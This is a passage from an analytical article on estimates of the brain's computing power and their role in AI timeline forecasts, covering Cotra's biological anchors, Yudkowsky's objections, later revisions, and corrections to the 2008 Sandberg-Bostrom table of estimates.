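| K computer, 2013 | 1.7 × 10⁹ | 10¹³ | Point | 2,400 |
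| Fudan, 2024 | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10¹³ | Point | 120 |
| Fugaku, mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 × 10⁶ | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | Many compartments | 32 |

### Size without performance

An artificial neural network takes the same number of FLOPs to run before training, when its weights are random and its output is nonsense, as after training, when it may be able to translate a language. Similarly, simulating 86 billion neurons with guessed connections shows how much computing power it takes to run a network of that size and type. It doesn't show whether the network would behave like a brain with the right connections, or whether a much smaller one could do the same job.

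A simulation could provide evidence about performance if the model did a task that researchers could compare with an animal's behaviour. Much smaller models have come closer to this. In 2024 a group at Berkeley simulated a fruit fly's brain using the measured wiring of its 140,000 neurons, as Schons describes. When the group stimulated the taste neurons with simulated sugar, the model activated the neurons involved in feeding, and its activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The group had silenced most of the virtual brain, so the model reproduced only a small part of what a fly does. Nobody had specified a comparable test that a cat-scale network could fail.

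Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues (2019) argued that large simulations will probably be indispensable for explaining how the behaviour of single neurons gives rise to the activity of whole brain systems. Experiments can record a few neurons closely or a whole brain coarsely, but a simulation gives access to every neuron in the model at once. Modha's team followed a stimulus as it spread through their network and found that the pattern resembled recordings from real brains. Einevoll and colleagues wanted a set of simulators, each using a kind of neuron model with a different level of detail.

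Scale matters for this purpose because modellers who reduce the number of neurons must also reduce the number of synapses on each one or connect the remaining neurons more densely, and either change can alter how the neurons fire together. A patch of cortex about a millimetre across, with some 80,000 neurons, is about the smallest piece in which each neuron can have a realistic number of local synapses. *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (2021) describes running such a patch faster than real time on a single conventional computer node.

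Speed is especially important for studying learning, which can take hours or days. Simulating one hour of brain activity would take 100 days at the K computer's speed, five days at Fudan's, and almost 500 years on Izhikevich's 27 processors.

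## Brain compute in AI forecasts, 2020–2026

Moravec and Kurzweil wanted to know when a computer would be fast enough to run a human-level mind. Since 2020, forecasters have focused more on how much computation it would take to train one, and they use the brain's computing power as an input to that estimate. A computer as fast as the brain might need many thousands of years to train a program that it could run easily.

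Earlier forecasters had little reason to expect that more computing power would reliably produce better models. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky recalled that in the 1980s a programmer wrote a chess program, ran it, and it played chess. As late as 2007, the leading entry in a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings averaged the predictions of 107 separate models, because nobody had a reliable way to use more computing power to make one better model.

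### A lifetime as a training run

Carlsmith's estimate that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough to match the brain soon became part of a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, his colleague at Open Philanthropy. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), she tried to estimate when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Her "anchors" are biological quantities that she used as starting points for estimating how much computation the training would require.

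The simplest, the lifetime anchor, treats growing up as a training run. Cotra assumed that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to go from infancy to peak productivity:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOPs.

That was only about ten times the computation DeepMind had used in 2019 to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Cotra doubted that transformative AI would take so little computation, and put the median requirement at 10²⁷ FLOPs, about 1,000 times higher, a factor she chose "somewhat arbitrarily".

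Cotra had three reasons for a large adjustment. First, neural networks learn from far more data than people do. A person would need about 100 lifetimes to read the text used to train the language model GPT-3, and AlphaStar trained on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Second, babies may be born with some knowledge from evolution, such as what faces look like. Third, Paul Christiano had found that machines typically use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts but cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. Cotra thought that a lifetime of learning was more like making a brain than running one.

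She then adjusted the lifetime anchor for what companies had already tried. AlphaStar cost about $1 million to train, and she expected that if a similar amount of computation were enough for transformative AI, some company would already have built it. She therefore gave no probability to requirements below 10²³ FLOPs and reduced the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the anchor's distribution, which presumably explains why CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives its median as about 10²⁸.

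Training runs have since passed the unadjusted total. One published estimate of the training compute for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, or 500 lifetimes of brain activity by Cotra's arithmetic. That is only a twentieth of 10²⁸, but her figures assume the training methods of 2020. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, as more recent measurements suggest, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOPs with 2020 methods.

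Grok 4 did not transform the world economy, so the lifetime anchor's median was probably too low. Cotra had expected it to be too low and gave the anchor a weight of only 5%. The evidence is not conclusive, because progress in training language models may not fully carry over to a transformative system.

### Brain-sized networks

Cotra gave most of her weight to calculations that base the size of a neural network on the brain. She assumed that a transformative network would run at about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times her central estimate for the brain, because engineers' designs are probably less efficient than evolution's.

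She used that speed to estimate the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network that correspond roughly to the strengths of synapses. Existing networks performed between 1 and 100 FLOPs per parameter each time they ran. She estimated that a network working at human speed would need to run between 0.1 and 10 times a second, based partly on how often synapses receive impulses and partly on how fast people speak and react. These figures give 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. She centred her estimate on about 3 × 10¹⁴, which is within the usual range of estimates for the number of synapses in the brain.

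The training cost is then

FLOPs = FLOPs per second × seconds per example × number of examples.

The number of examples rises with the number of parameters. The seconds per example, which Cotra called the effective horizon length, reflect how long the network must run on a task before it gets feedback on its performance. She considered values from one second to several years plausible and called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

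Yudkowsky gives her figure for the number of examples as about 10¹³. With 32 seconds per example, the total is

10¹⁶ × 32 × 10¹³ ≈ 3 × 10³⁰ FLOPs,

and with five years per example it is about 1.6 × 10³⁷. Both are within a factor of ten of the medians Cotra reported, which run from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ depending on the horizon. The horizon can thus change the answer by a factor of millions. A tenfold error in the brain estimate changes it by a factor of up to about a hundred, because a larger network costs more to run and also needs more examples.

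| Anchor | What sets the training cost | How the human brain estimate enters | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 32 years of brain activity | Multiplied by time | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Examples lasting seconds to minutes | Sets speed and number of parameters | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Examples lasting hours to days | Sets speed and number of parameters | 30% |
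| Neural network, long horizon | Examples lasting months to years | Sets speed and number of parameters | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | Sets speed only | 10% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | Hardly at all | 10% |
| None of these | More computation than evolution used | Not at all | 10% |

The brain estimate therefore affects anchors with 80% of the weight. The evolution anchor instead depends on an estimate of the computation done by nematodes, which are tiny worms. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals the size of nematodes were alive at any time, each performing 10⁴ FLOP/s, for 10¹⁶ seconds, which gives 10⁴¹ FLOPs. By her figures, the brains of the seven billion people alive today perform fewer FLOP/s in total than the world's nematodes.

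She also used estimates for animals to test the genome anchor. A network with a tenth of a mouse's computing power would run at 10¹¹ FLOP/s. If it needed only as many parameters as a genome has bytes (7.5 × 10⁸) and one hour-long example per parameter, training it to learn new video games would take 2.7 × 10²³ FLOPs and cost a few million dollars. Companies could easily have afforded that, but nobody had produced such a network, so she counted this as substantial evidence against the anchor.

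The framework implied that the AI systems of 2020 should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees. Cotra saw no obvious conflict with the facts, but the comparison is too vague to be much of a test. She later acknowledged she had no idea how good a mouse would be at programming if people had spent thousands of years breeding mice to write code.

### Yudkowsky's objection

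Cotra's model gave a 10% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Scott Alexander's blog post *Biological Anchors* on Astral Codex Ten. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Forecasting Transformative AI* on Cold Takes that he found Cotra's forecast the most informative available, with some caveats.

Yudkowsky thought the whole method was useless for predicting dates. He argued this mostly through imaginary conversations with Moravec and Open Philanthropy.

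He argued that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power each level of knowledge requires. Forecasters can graph only the first. In the conversation, Moravec expects human-level AI in about 2010, when supercomputers would reach 10¹³ operations per second. They passed that speed before 2005, but no such AI appeared.

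Yudkowsky also compared computation with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He expected the same to be true of computation. He rejected both Cotra's 10¹⁶ operations per second and her 10¹³ training examples, even as the middle of a wide range.

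The energy comparison is weaker than it looks because a chip's energy use depends on its materials and wiring, whereas the number of steps it takes depends at least partly on the problem. Cotra also never assumed that AI would use computation as efficiently as a brain does. But she had to guess the size of the difference, and that guess is as hard to defend as Yudkowsky suggested.

He was confident that people could in principle build an equally capable mind with less computation than the brain uses. Neurons seldom fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain must do a huge number of things at once, and a fast processor can imitate slow parallel steps more easily than slow parallel hardware can imitate fast sequential ones. Neurons are also noisy, and they spend so much energy pumping ions across their membranes that he estimated the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently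 than the laws of thermodynamics allow.

Yudkowsky's efficiency figure implies a speed, though he didn't calculate it. At body temperature, erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 20 watts could power at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Dividing by half a million gives about 10¹⁶ elementary steps per second. This is ten times Carlsmith's 10¹⁵, though the steps are smaller than FLOPs. Yudkowsky thinks AI might be possible with far less compute. He wrote that he thinks about how people with perfect knowledge might build it on a home computer from 1995. Such a computer would run at roughly 10⁸ operations per second, ten million times below Carlsmith's figure.

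Yudkowsky then had his imaginary opponents object that if the forecast was uninformative, he could not also claim that its date was predictably too late. He accepted that there was "some justice" in this and separated the two claims. He considered the method uninformative, and he expected an earlier date because of his own view of AI, which was independent of the method.

He also suggested a better version of this approach, though he considered it the same mistake. Forecasters could treat the computation used by evolution as the amount people would need if they knew almost nothing about building AI, and the computation of a single brain as a much lower amount that they would approach as they learned more. By his rough estimate, the discovery of modern training methods had already reduced the requirement to ten orders of magnitude below evolution's. In this version, the brain estimate shows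 the direction of progress but not when AI will arrive.

He also found the answer suspicious because it fitted an old pattern. The writer Charles Platt had observed decades earlier that forecasters always put human-level AI about thirty years away, and the 2020 report's median was about 2050. Kurzweil's 1999 forecast of human-level AI by 2029 had also looked thirty years ahead.

### Why the date moved

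Forecasts soon stopped fitting Platt's pattern. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%. She had decided that an AI able to automate most AI research would be enough, because it could then help build more capable systems. She also thought training might need only short examples, since programming and AI research give quick feedback. Finally, she had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020.

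None of these changes involved a new estimate for the brain. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that developers had been making networks too large and training them on too little data. They could therefore get better results from the same computation, which should bring powerful AI closer. But Cotra counted the finding as a reason for delay, because her model depended on brain size and a network as large as the brain would now need more data. Readers objected that developers care about a system's capability and have no reason to insist on a brain-sized network.

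In 2026 Alexander returned to the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He blamed most of the error on algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in training methods that reduce the computation needed for a given result. Cotra had assumed that efficiency would rise by about 30% a year, but it rose by about 200% a year, according to figures that John Crox took from the research group Epoch AI.

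Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she expected progress on transformative AI to be harder. Later research found that methods improve much faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones. Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

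Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute, meaning computation adjusted for better methods, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Alexander put the gap between the training runs of 2020 and the requirement for human-level AI at about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take about 22 years to close at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development, had a median of 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the model gave 2030.

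If the brain estimate is ten times too low, the training requirement is up to a hundred times too low, and the forecast date is later by less than four years at the slower of these growth rates and less than two at the faster. A thousandfold error would mean a delay of about eleven years or six. If matching the brain took the roadmap's 10²² FLOP/s for electrophysiology, the delay would be about 25 years or 14. These delays assume that growth continues at the same pace, which becomes less likely as training runs get more expensive.

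Alexander also found that the choice of anchors hardly affected the median. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so Cotra's elaborate model gives almost the same date as a single calculation based on a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours or days. Alexander wasn't sure whether this showed good judgement or luck.

This history partly supports both sides. Yudkowsky was right that the forecast date was too late and that the missing information was mostly about knowledge. But he expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant, and Alexander saw no such change by early 2026. He also suspected that a network of GPT-3's type would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level, even at brain size. Developers made much better systems by scaling up such networks, although from 2024 they also gained a lot by letting the systems compute for longer before answering.

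A corrected date of 2030 does not confirm the brain estimate. Alexander noted that the date matched what people in the field already expected, and no forecast of human-level AI could be checked until such AI arrived. Yudkowsky had complained that the model had enough adjustable numbers to produce almost any date. Cotra's 2022 revision changed several of them at once, which gives his complaint some support.

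### What forecasters use now

The brain estimate is still used mainly in models based on Cotra's, such as Davidson's, and even there recent revisions have concentrated on other inputs. Crox's comparison covered spending on AI, the price of computation, the length of training runs and algorithmic progress, all of which researchers can measure in the AI industry without knowing anything about neurons. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* had earlier helped explain Cotra's framework to a wider audience, and later data from Epoch AI made it possible to correct the growth rates.

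The AI Futures Project, which publishes regular forecasts, starts instead from the length of programming tasks that AI systems can complete, which the research organisation METR measures by the time a skilled person would need. Its model uses these measurements to estimate the effective compute required for an Automated Coder, and predicts when companies will have one. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

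In rough outline, the modellers look at how task length has grown with effective compute, decide how long a task an Automated Coder must be able to handle, and calculate how much more effective compute that would take. Task length replaces the brain estimate used as the target in Cotra's model.

The new target has the advantage of coming from tests of real AI systems, but forecasters still have to choose the length of task that matters. Alexander reported that the AI Futures team thought AI would need to handle tasks of between a few weeks and a few months before it could seriously speed up its own development, and that the equivalent point on METR's scale might be quite different. In early 2026, when he wrote, the best systems could handle tasks of several hours. The model therefore has to extend the trend well beyond anything METR had measured, much as Moravec and Kurzweil extended the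 trend in computer prices.

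## How compilations produced their ranges and central values

Cotra took her brain estimate from a single report. Others have started from a list of published estimates and quoted its extremes or a central value. Sandberg and Bostrom made the most influential list, in an appendix to their 2008 roadmap. AI Impacts copied it in 2015 and added a few estimates. Carlsmith reviewed the literature again in 2020. In 2019, the forecasting website Metaculus instead asked its users for estimates.

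### The 2008 table

Sandberg and Bostrom's table has eighteen rows. Five give only the size of the brain's memory, and thirteen give a rate. Four of the rates are in FLOP/s, and the rest are in MIPS or in operations, synaptic operations, bits or terabytes per second. John Fiala's row, in terabytes per second, measures how much data a computer would have to move, so it doesn't belong on the same scale. Here are the other twelve rates, with each multiplication redone from the inputs that Sandberg and Bostrom list.

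| Estimate | Inputs | Printed rate per second | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuszynski, 2006 | 8 × 10¹⁹ protein units, each switching every nanosecond | 10²⁸ FLOPs | 8 × 10²⁸ |
| Thagard, 2002 | Up to 10¹⁷ proteins | 10²³ FLOPs | No rate given |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, no author | 10¹¹ neurons × 10⁴ compartments × 1,200 FLOPs | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 impulses × 5 bits | 10¹⁷ operations | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ |
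| Malickas, 1996 | 10¹¹ neurons × 100 to 10,000 synapses × 100 to 1,000 impulses | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ synaptic operations | Same |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10¹¹ neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 calculations | 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs | Same |
| Dix, 2005 | 10¹⁰ neurons × 10,000 synapses × 100 cycles | 10¹⁶ synaptic operations | Same |
| Merkle, 1989 | Energy supply ÷ energy per impulse | 2 × 10¹⁵ operations | Same |
| Freitas, 1996 | 10¹⁰ neurons × 1,000 synapses × 10 impulses | 10¹⁴ bits | Same |
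| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled up | 10⁸ MIPS | Same |
| Merkle, 1989 | Retina, scaled up | 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations | Same |
| Seitz, undated | 50 to 200 billion neurons × 20,000 synapses × 40 impulses | 2 × 10¹² synaptic operations | 2 × 10¹⁶ to 1.6 × 10¹⁷ |

Seitz's printed rate is far too low because it leaves out the synapses. Fifty billion neurons firing 40 times a second produce 2 × 10¹² impulses a second, and each impulse reaches 20,000 synapses, for a total of 4 × 10¹⁶ synaptic events a second. The table calls the synapses "shared", which may mean that the total should be halved, so the recalculated range is 2 × 10¹⁶ to 4 × 10¹⁶. The memory figure in the same row does include the synapses, since one byte for each of 5 × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses gives the printed 4 × 10¹⁵ to 8 × 10¹⁵ bits. The correction moves Seitz from near the bottom of the table to the upper middle.

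The Hodgkin-Huxley row has a mistake in its unit of time. Its figure of 1,200 FLOPs comes from Izhikevich's 2004 comparison of neuron models, where it is the computation needed to simulate one millisecond. Sandberg and Bostrom used it for one second. Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) gives 1.2 million FLOPs for a full second, which raises the row's total a thousandfold to 1.2 × 10²¹. The corrected total agrees with the lower reading of the roadmap's own estimate for electrophysiology.

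The note beside Moravec's figure also mistakenly lists "1,000 MIPS neurons". His figure of 1,000 MIPS was for the whole retina. A brain of 10¹¹ neurons at 1,000 MIPS each would need 10²⁰ instructions per second, a million times his total.

The twelve rows provide far fewer than twelve independent pieces of evidence. Nine multiply a number of parts by a rate, and six of those use neurons, synapses and firing rates. Three of the six take 100 cycles or impulses a second as their rate or as the bottom of their range. Moravec's row and one of Merkle's depend on the retina. Merkle's energy calculation is the only one not closely related to another in the table.

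Alan Dix's row shows that the estimates in a compilation may not share a unit. Dix, a computer scientist at Lancaster University, made his estimate while comparing the brain with the internet. In *the brain and the web*, he defined a "nuop", or neural operation, as a small multiplication and an addition, and estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁶ a second. He thought that 100 million home computers connected to the internet could manage the same number. He also wrote that a nuop is a lot simpler than a floating point operation, a difference that readers would miss if they found his 10¹⁶ in a list headed "FLOPS".

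### The memory rows

Estimates of memory vary even more than estimates of speed, partly because researchers disagreed about what a computer would need to store. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak counted one bit for each of 10¹³ synapses. Dix also counted the brain's wiring, with 34 bits to identify the neuron at the other end of each synapse and 6 bits for the synapse's strength, which comes to 4 × 10¹⁵ bits for 10¹⁴ synapses. Leitl used nearly the same method with a tenth as many synapses, so he should have got about 4 × 10¹⁴ or 6 × 10¹⁴ bits, but the table has 5 × 10¹⁵.

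Thomas Landauer's estimate is much lower because he based it on memory experiments instead of a count of synapses. He estimated from the experiments that people learn about two bits per second while awake. The table gives his total as 1.5 × 10⁹ bits, or 10⁹ after forgetting. At sixteen waking hours a day, a person would take about 36 years to learn 1.5 × 10⁹ bits.

The largest entry, from Wang and colleagues (2003), is 10⁸⁴³² bits. Sandberg and Bostrom note that this is far more information than physics allows in any object of the brain's size. The number seems to come from counting possible states as bits. A neuron with 1,000 connections could have about 10⁸⁴³² different sets of partners among 10¹¹ neurons. Recording which set it has takes the base-two logarithm of that number, or about 28,000 bits. For 10¹¹ neurons the total is 2.8 × 10¹⁵ bits, close to Dix's estimate.

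Two other memory entries need correcting. The Hodgkin-Huxley row gives 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits, but 14 bytes for each of its 10¹⁵ compartments comes to 1.12 × 10¹⁷ bits. Multiplying by the number of neurons a second time produces the printed figure. Sandberg and Bostrom also repeat Merkle's misreading of von Neumann's 10²⁰ bits as a record of all the impulses in a lifetime.

### Where 10¹² and 10²⁸ come from

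AI Impacts quotes a range of 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s from this table. Its researchers wrote that they had not reviewed the estimates and that some "do not appear superficially credible to us". AI Impacts last updated the page in July 2019 and had not substantially reviewed the literature since 2015.

The bottom of the range is the low end of Merkle's calculation from the retina, although his own final range started at 10¹³.

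The top of the range comes from the physicist Jack Tuszynski, who studied microtubules, filaments made of paired proteins called dimers. He treated the state of each dimer as one bit and assumed that it could switch every nanosecond. He counted 800,000 times as many parts as Dix did, each acting ten million times as often.

The philosopher Paul Thagard made a similar argument about proteins in general. He held that the brain has many more computing elements than neurons, possibly as many as its 10¹⁷ protein molecules. With 10¹⁷ elements, a total of 10²³ FLOP/s requires each molecule to perform a million operations a second.

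Both figures conflict with the brain's energy supply if they are meant as rates at which the brain itself computes. If every operation erased a bit, the thermodynamic minimum would be 300 watts for Thagard's 10²³ and 30 megawatts for Tuszynski's 10²⁸, while the brain runs on about 20 watts. (The physicist Rolf Landauer discovered this limit, not Thomas Landauer, the psychologist in the table.) Operations that never erase information could in theory avoid this energy requirement, but nobody has shown that the brain's proteins work this way.

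The energy limit does not apply to the computing power needed to simulate the proteins, which could be much higher. Sandberg and Bostrom classed Tuszynski's estimate at level 10 on their scale of detail, and they themselves estimated 10⁴³ for simulating a brain at that level.

Ten of the sixteen orders of magnitude therefore lie between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁸, where the printed table has only two rows, Thagard and Tuszynski. Another four, from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁸, separate Freitas from the top of Malickas's range, because Malickas's highest synapse count and highest firing rate are each a hundred times Freitas's. The last two come from different ways of scaling up the retina. Merkle's lowest multiplier was 100 and Moravec's was 100,000, but Moravec's total is only 100 times higher because he started from a tenth of Merkle's figure for the retina.

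With the Hodgkin-Huxley row corrected to 10²¹, dividing neurons into thousands of compartments accounts for about three of the top ten orders of magnitude, and counting molecules accounts for the other seven. Better measurements of synapses and firing rates could narrow the middle of the range but not the top, where the disagreement is over which parts of a cell take part in thinking.

### Finding a middle

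Anyone who wants a single number has to combine figures that differ by many orders of magnitude. An ordinary average would be useless, because the largest figure would swamp the rest. The usual choices are the median, which is the middle value, and the geometric mean, which averages the exponents. For the twelve rates, using the midpoint of the exponents wherever an author gave a range, the results are:

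| Rows included | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve, as printed | 9 × 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Without Tuszynski and Thagard | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| All twelve, with Seitz and Hodgkin-Huxley corrected | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 2.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Corrected, without Tuszynski and Thagard | 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| The same ten, at one impulse per second for each synapse | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ |

Dropping the two molecular rows from the printed table lowers the geometric mean by a factor of 50 and the median by a factor of about three. The median changes less because it ignores how far away the extremes are, but it still depends on how many rows of each kind the compiler included. Six of the table's rows multiply the number of synapses by firing rates because that was the easiest estimate to make.

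The last line of the table applies the top of Carlsmith's range for firing rates to those six rows and leaves the other four unchanged. This lowers the median by a factor of more than 100, a larger change than adding or removing the molecular rows makes. The older estimates share an assumption about firing rates, so averaging them does not remove the error.

### The figure from TEPS

AI Impacts also made its own estimate. It used TEPS, a measure of how fast a computer follows links through a network, because moving information seemed a likely bottleneck for both brains and large computers. In *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (2015), Katja Grace, the organisation's lead researcher, explained that a brain cannot run the test, but it is already a network, in which an impulse crossing a synapse is equivalent to following a link.

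AI Impacts multiplied its estimate of 1.8 × 10¹⁴ to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses by 0.1 to 2 impulses per second:

1.8 × 10¹⁴ × 0.1 = 0.18 × 10¹⁴ TEPS, and 3.2 × 10¹⁴ × 2 = 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS.

The fastest computer on the test at the time, Sequoia, scored 0.23 × 10¹⁴, just above the bottom of the range for the brain. In the test, a computer searches outwards from a starting point through a large random network. Each point has an average of 32 links, compared with 3,600 to 6,400 for a neuron by AI Impacts' count. AI Impacts' researchers expected this difference to matter little, because search time depends mostly on the total number of links. They also assumed that one impulse carries about as much information as one step of the search.

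Dividing the brain's estimated TEPS by the supercomputers' ratio of 1.9 billion TEPS per 10¹² FLOP/s gives the range of 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This conversion in effect assumes that the brain does about 530 FLOPs for each impulse at each synapse. That figure comes from how engineers balanced arithmetic against communication in eight machines, most of them built for buyers who cared about arithmetic, and no evidence about the brain supports it. At one FLOP per impulse at each synapse, the same biology would give 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, well within Carlsmith's range for synaptic operations.

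AI Impacts recommended TEPS partly as a "relatively independent complement" to estimates of computation, but only the untested conversion is independent. The first step multiplies synapses by firing rates, as the rows in the 2008 table do. AI Impacts still used 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ as its working range when it estimated the cost of human-level hardware, warning that the range did not reflect doubts about the method.

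### The median of 10¹⁸

The figure of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which Carey gave as the median of the estimates AI Impacts had collected, has a different origin. It doesn't match the 2008 table, whose median is 1.4 × 10¹⁶, and AI Impacts' page of estimates doesn't give a median at all. Carey said that the collection ran from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵. Those are the ends of a much shorter list in Grace (2015), *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*:

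- 3 × 10¹³, from Moravec
- 10¹⁶, from Kurzweil
- 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵, from the roadmap's three most plausible levels of detail

The middle of the five is 10¹⁸, so Carey was almost certainly using this list. Three of its entries come from one source, and they are alternatives, since an emulation would need only one of the three levels. Counting the roadmap once, at its middle level, leaves three figures with a median of 10¹⁶. Adding AI Impacts' TEPS estimate and Drexler's 10¹⁵ to the original five makes the median about 6 × 10¹⁶. (Drexler compared AI systems with parts of the brain that do similar work and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s exceeds the brain's "basic functional capacity".)

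The lowest figure is itself a conversion. Moravec's estimate was 10⁸ MIPS, and Grace used a formula that Sandberg and Bostrom had fitted to old computers:

MFLOPS = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89,

where MFLOPS are millions of FLOP/s. This gives 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, about a third of Moravec's 10¹⁴ instructions. Sandberg and Bostrom also suggested 0.8 as a safe value for the exponent, which would lower the result to 6 × 10¹², while an exponent of 1 would raise it to 2.3 × 10¹⁴. Grace needed only a rough answer, because a tenfold change in the requirement moved her dates by about four years.

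Her list was also more useful as a range than as a source for a central value. She estimated that, at 2015 prices, hardware equal to a brain cost between $3 an hour using Moravec's figure and $1 trillion an hour using the roadmap's highest. She placed the date when it would become affordable in a "half-century long haze". AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* used the same range of 10¹³·⁵ to 10²⁵ and got between $2 an hour and $700 billion an hour.

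Carey thought a second calculation supported 10¹⁸, an estimate of the computing power needed to simulate the whole brain with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons. He multiplied the roadmap's 10¹¹ neurons by 1.2 million FLOPs per second for each neuron. The product is 1.2 × 10¹⁷, a tenth of the figure he gave. The calculation also treats each neuron as a single compartment. With the 10,000 compartments per neuron that Sandberg and Bostrom assumed, the answer is 1.2 × 10²¹. The Hodgkin-Huxley row in the 2008 table does list 1.2 × 10¹⁸, but only because of a separate mistake about milliseconds.

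Carey used the median, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, to estimate when the largest AI training runs would use as much computation as a brain does in eighteen years, or 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. In July 2018 he calculated that AI developers would pass this total within three and a half years if the size of their largest experiments kept doubling every 3.5 months. They took about seven years to reach roughly that level, with Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs in 2025. The date depended on the central value. At Moravec's figure, AlphaGo Zero had already used nearly ten times the required computation. At 10²⁵ FLOP/s, Carey thought developers would run out of money before reaching the total.

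### Carlsmith's review and the Metaculus question

Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy sorts earlier estimates by the four methods instead of averaging them, so that a reader can see which ones repeat the same reasoning. He had not vetted the communication estimates, including AI Impacts', and said he included that method mostly to prompt further work. His own figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is the median of his probabilities for one type of brain model, the one he thought best fitted the evidence. It reflects his own uncertainty about that model, whereas Carey's median summarizes other people's estimates.

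He also refused to call 10¹⁵ the brain's "equivalent" in FLOP/s. In a summary on the website of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), he sorted the possible meanings of that phrase into four categories and found problems with each.

In March 2019, the physicist Anthony Aguirre asked Metaculus forecasters for the single number that Carlsmith avoided giving, in a question titled *What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability turn out to be?* The median answer from 126 forecasters is 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The middle half of the combined probability lies between 3.5 × 10¹⁴ and 5.4 × 10¹⁹, a factor of about 150,000. Seven percent lies below 10¹², lower than anything in the 2008 table, and 4% lies above 10²⁶. An earlier copy of the question, with 122 forecasters, had the same median and a slightly narrower middle half.

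The forecasters' median is close to the geometric mean of the twelve printed rates. This agreement is only weak evidence for either figure, because the forecasters could easily have read the published lists, and nobody can yet score their answers to a question that stays open until 2075.

*How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?* (Aguirre, 2019) also combines two quantities, the computing power needed to emulate a brain and the computing power needed for an AI to perform like a human. The question applies if by 2075 someone has built a full brain emulation, an AI that passes a demanding Turing test, or a computer that matches human intelligence, and someone then publishes an estimate of the computing power needed, accurate to within a factor of five. An emulation might need 10²² FLOP/s while a program that passes the test needs a tiny fraction of that, so two forecasters who agree about the brain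 could still give very different answers if they expect different machines to come first.

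## Did the estimates rise as computers improved?

Published estimates vary so widely that an author who wanted to keep the brain just ahead of current computers could always have found a respectable figure. Perhaps people raised their estimates each time hardware reached them, in which case an estimate is little more than the speed of the best computer of its time plus a margin. In 1974 the fastest computers ran at about 10⁸ operations per second, and Moravec put the brain at 10¹². By 1990 the fastest computers ran at about 2 × 10¹⁰, and Mead put the brain at 10¹⁶. In 2009 they had just passed 10¹⁵, and IBM's team expected a human-scale simulation to need 10¹⁸.

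The main compilers did not test whether the estimates rose as computers improved. Sandberg and Bostrom do not list their estimates by date, and Carlsmith sorts his by method. Charles Platt made a similar complaint, that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away, but it concerns dates rather than operations per second. The opposite charge is that forecasters choose dates within their own lifetimes, which would give them a reason to prefer low estimates.

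### The estimates beside the fastest computers

The table below gives whole-brain rates in date order. It omits memory figures, upper limits from physics and averages of other people's estimates. A figure that an author repeated appears once, at its first date. Carlsmith's review supplies several that have not come up so far:

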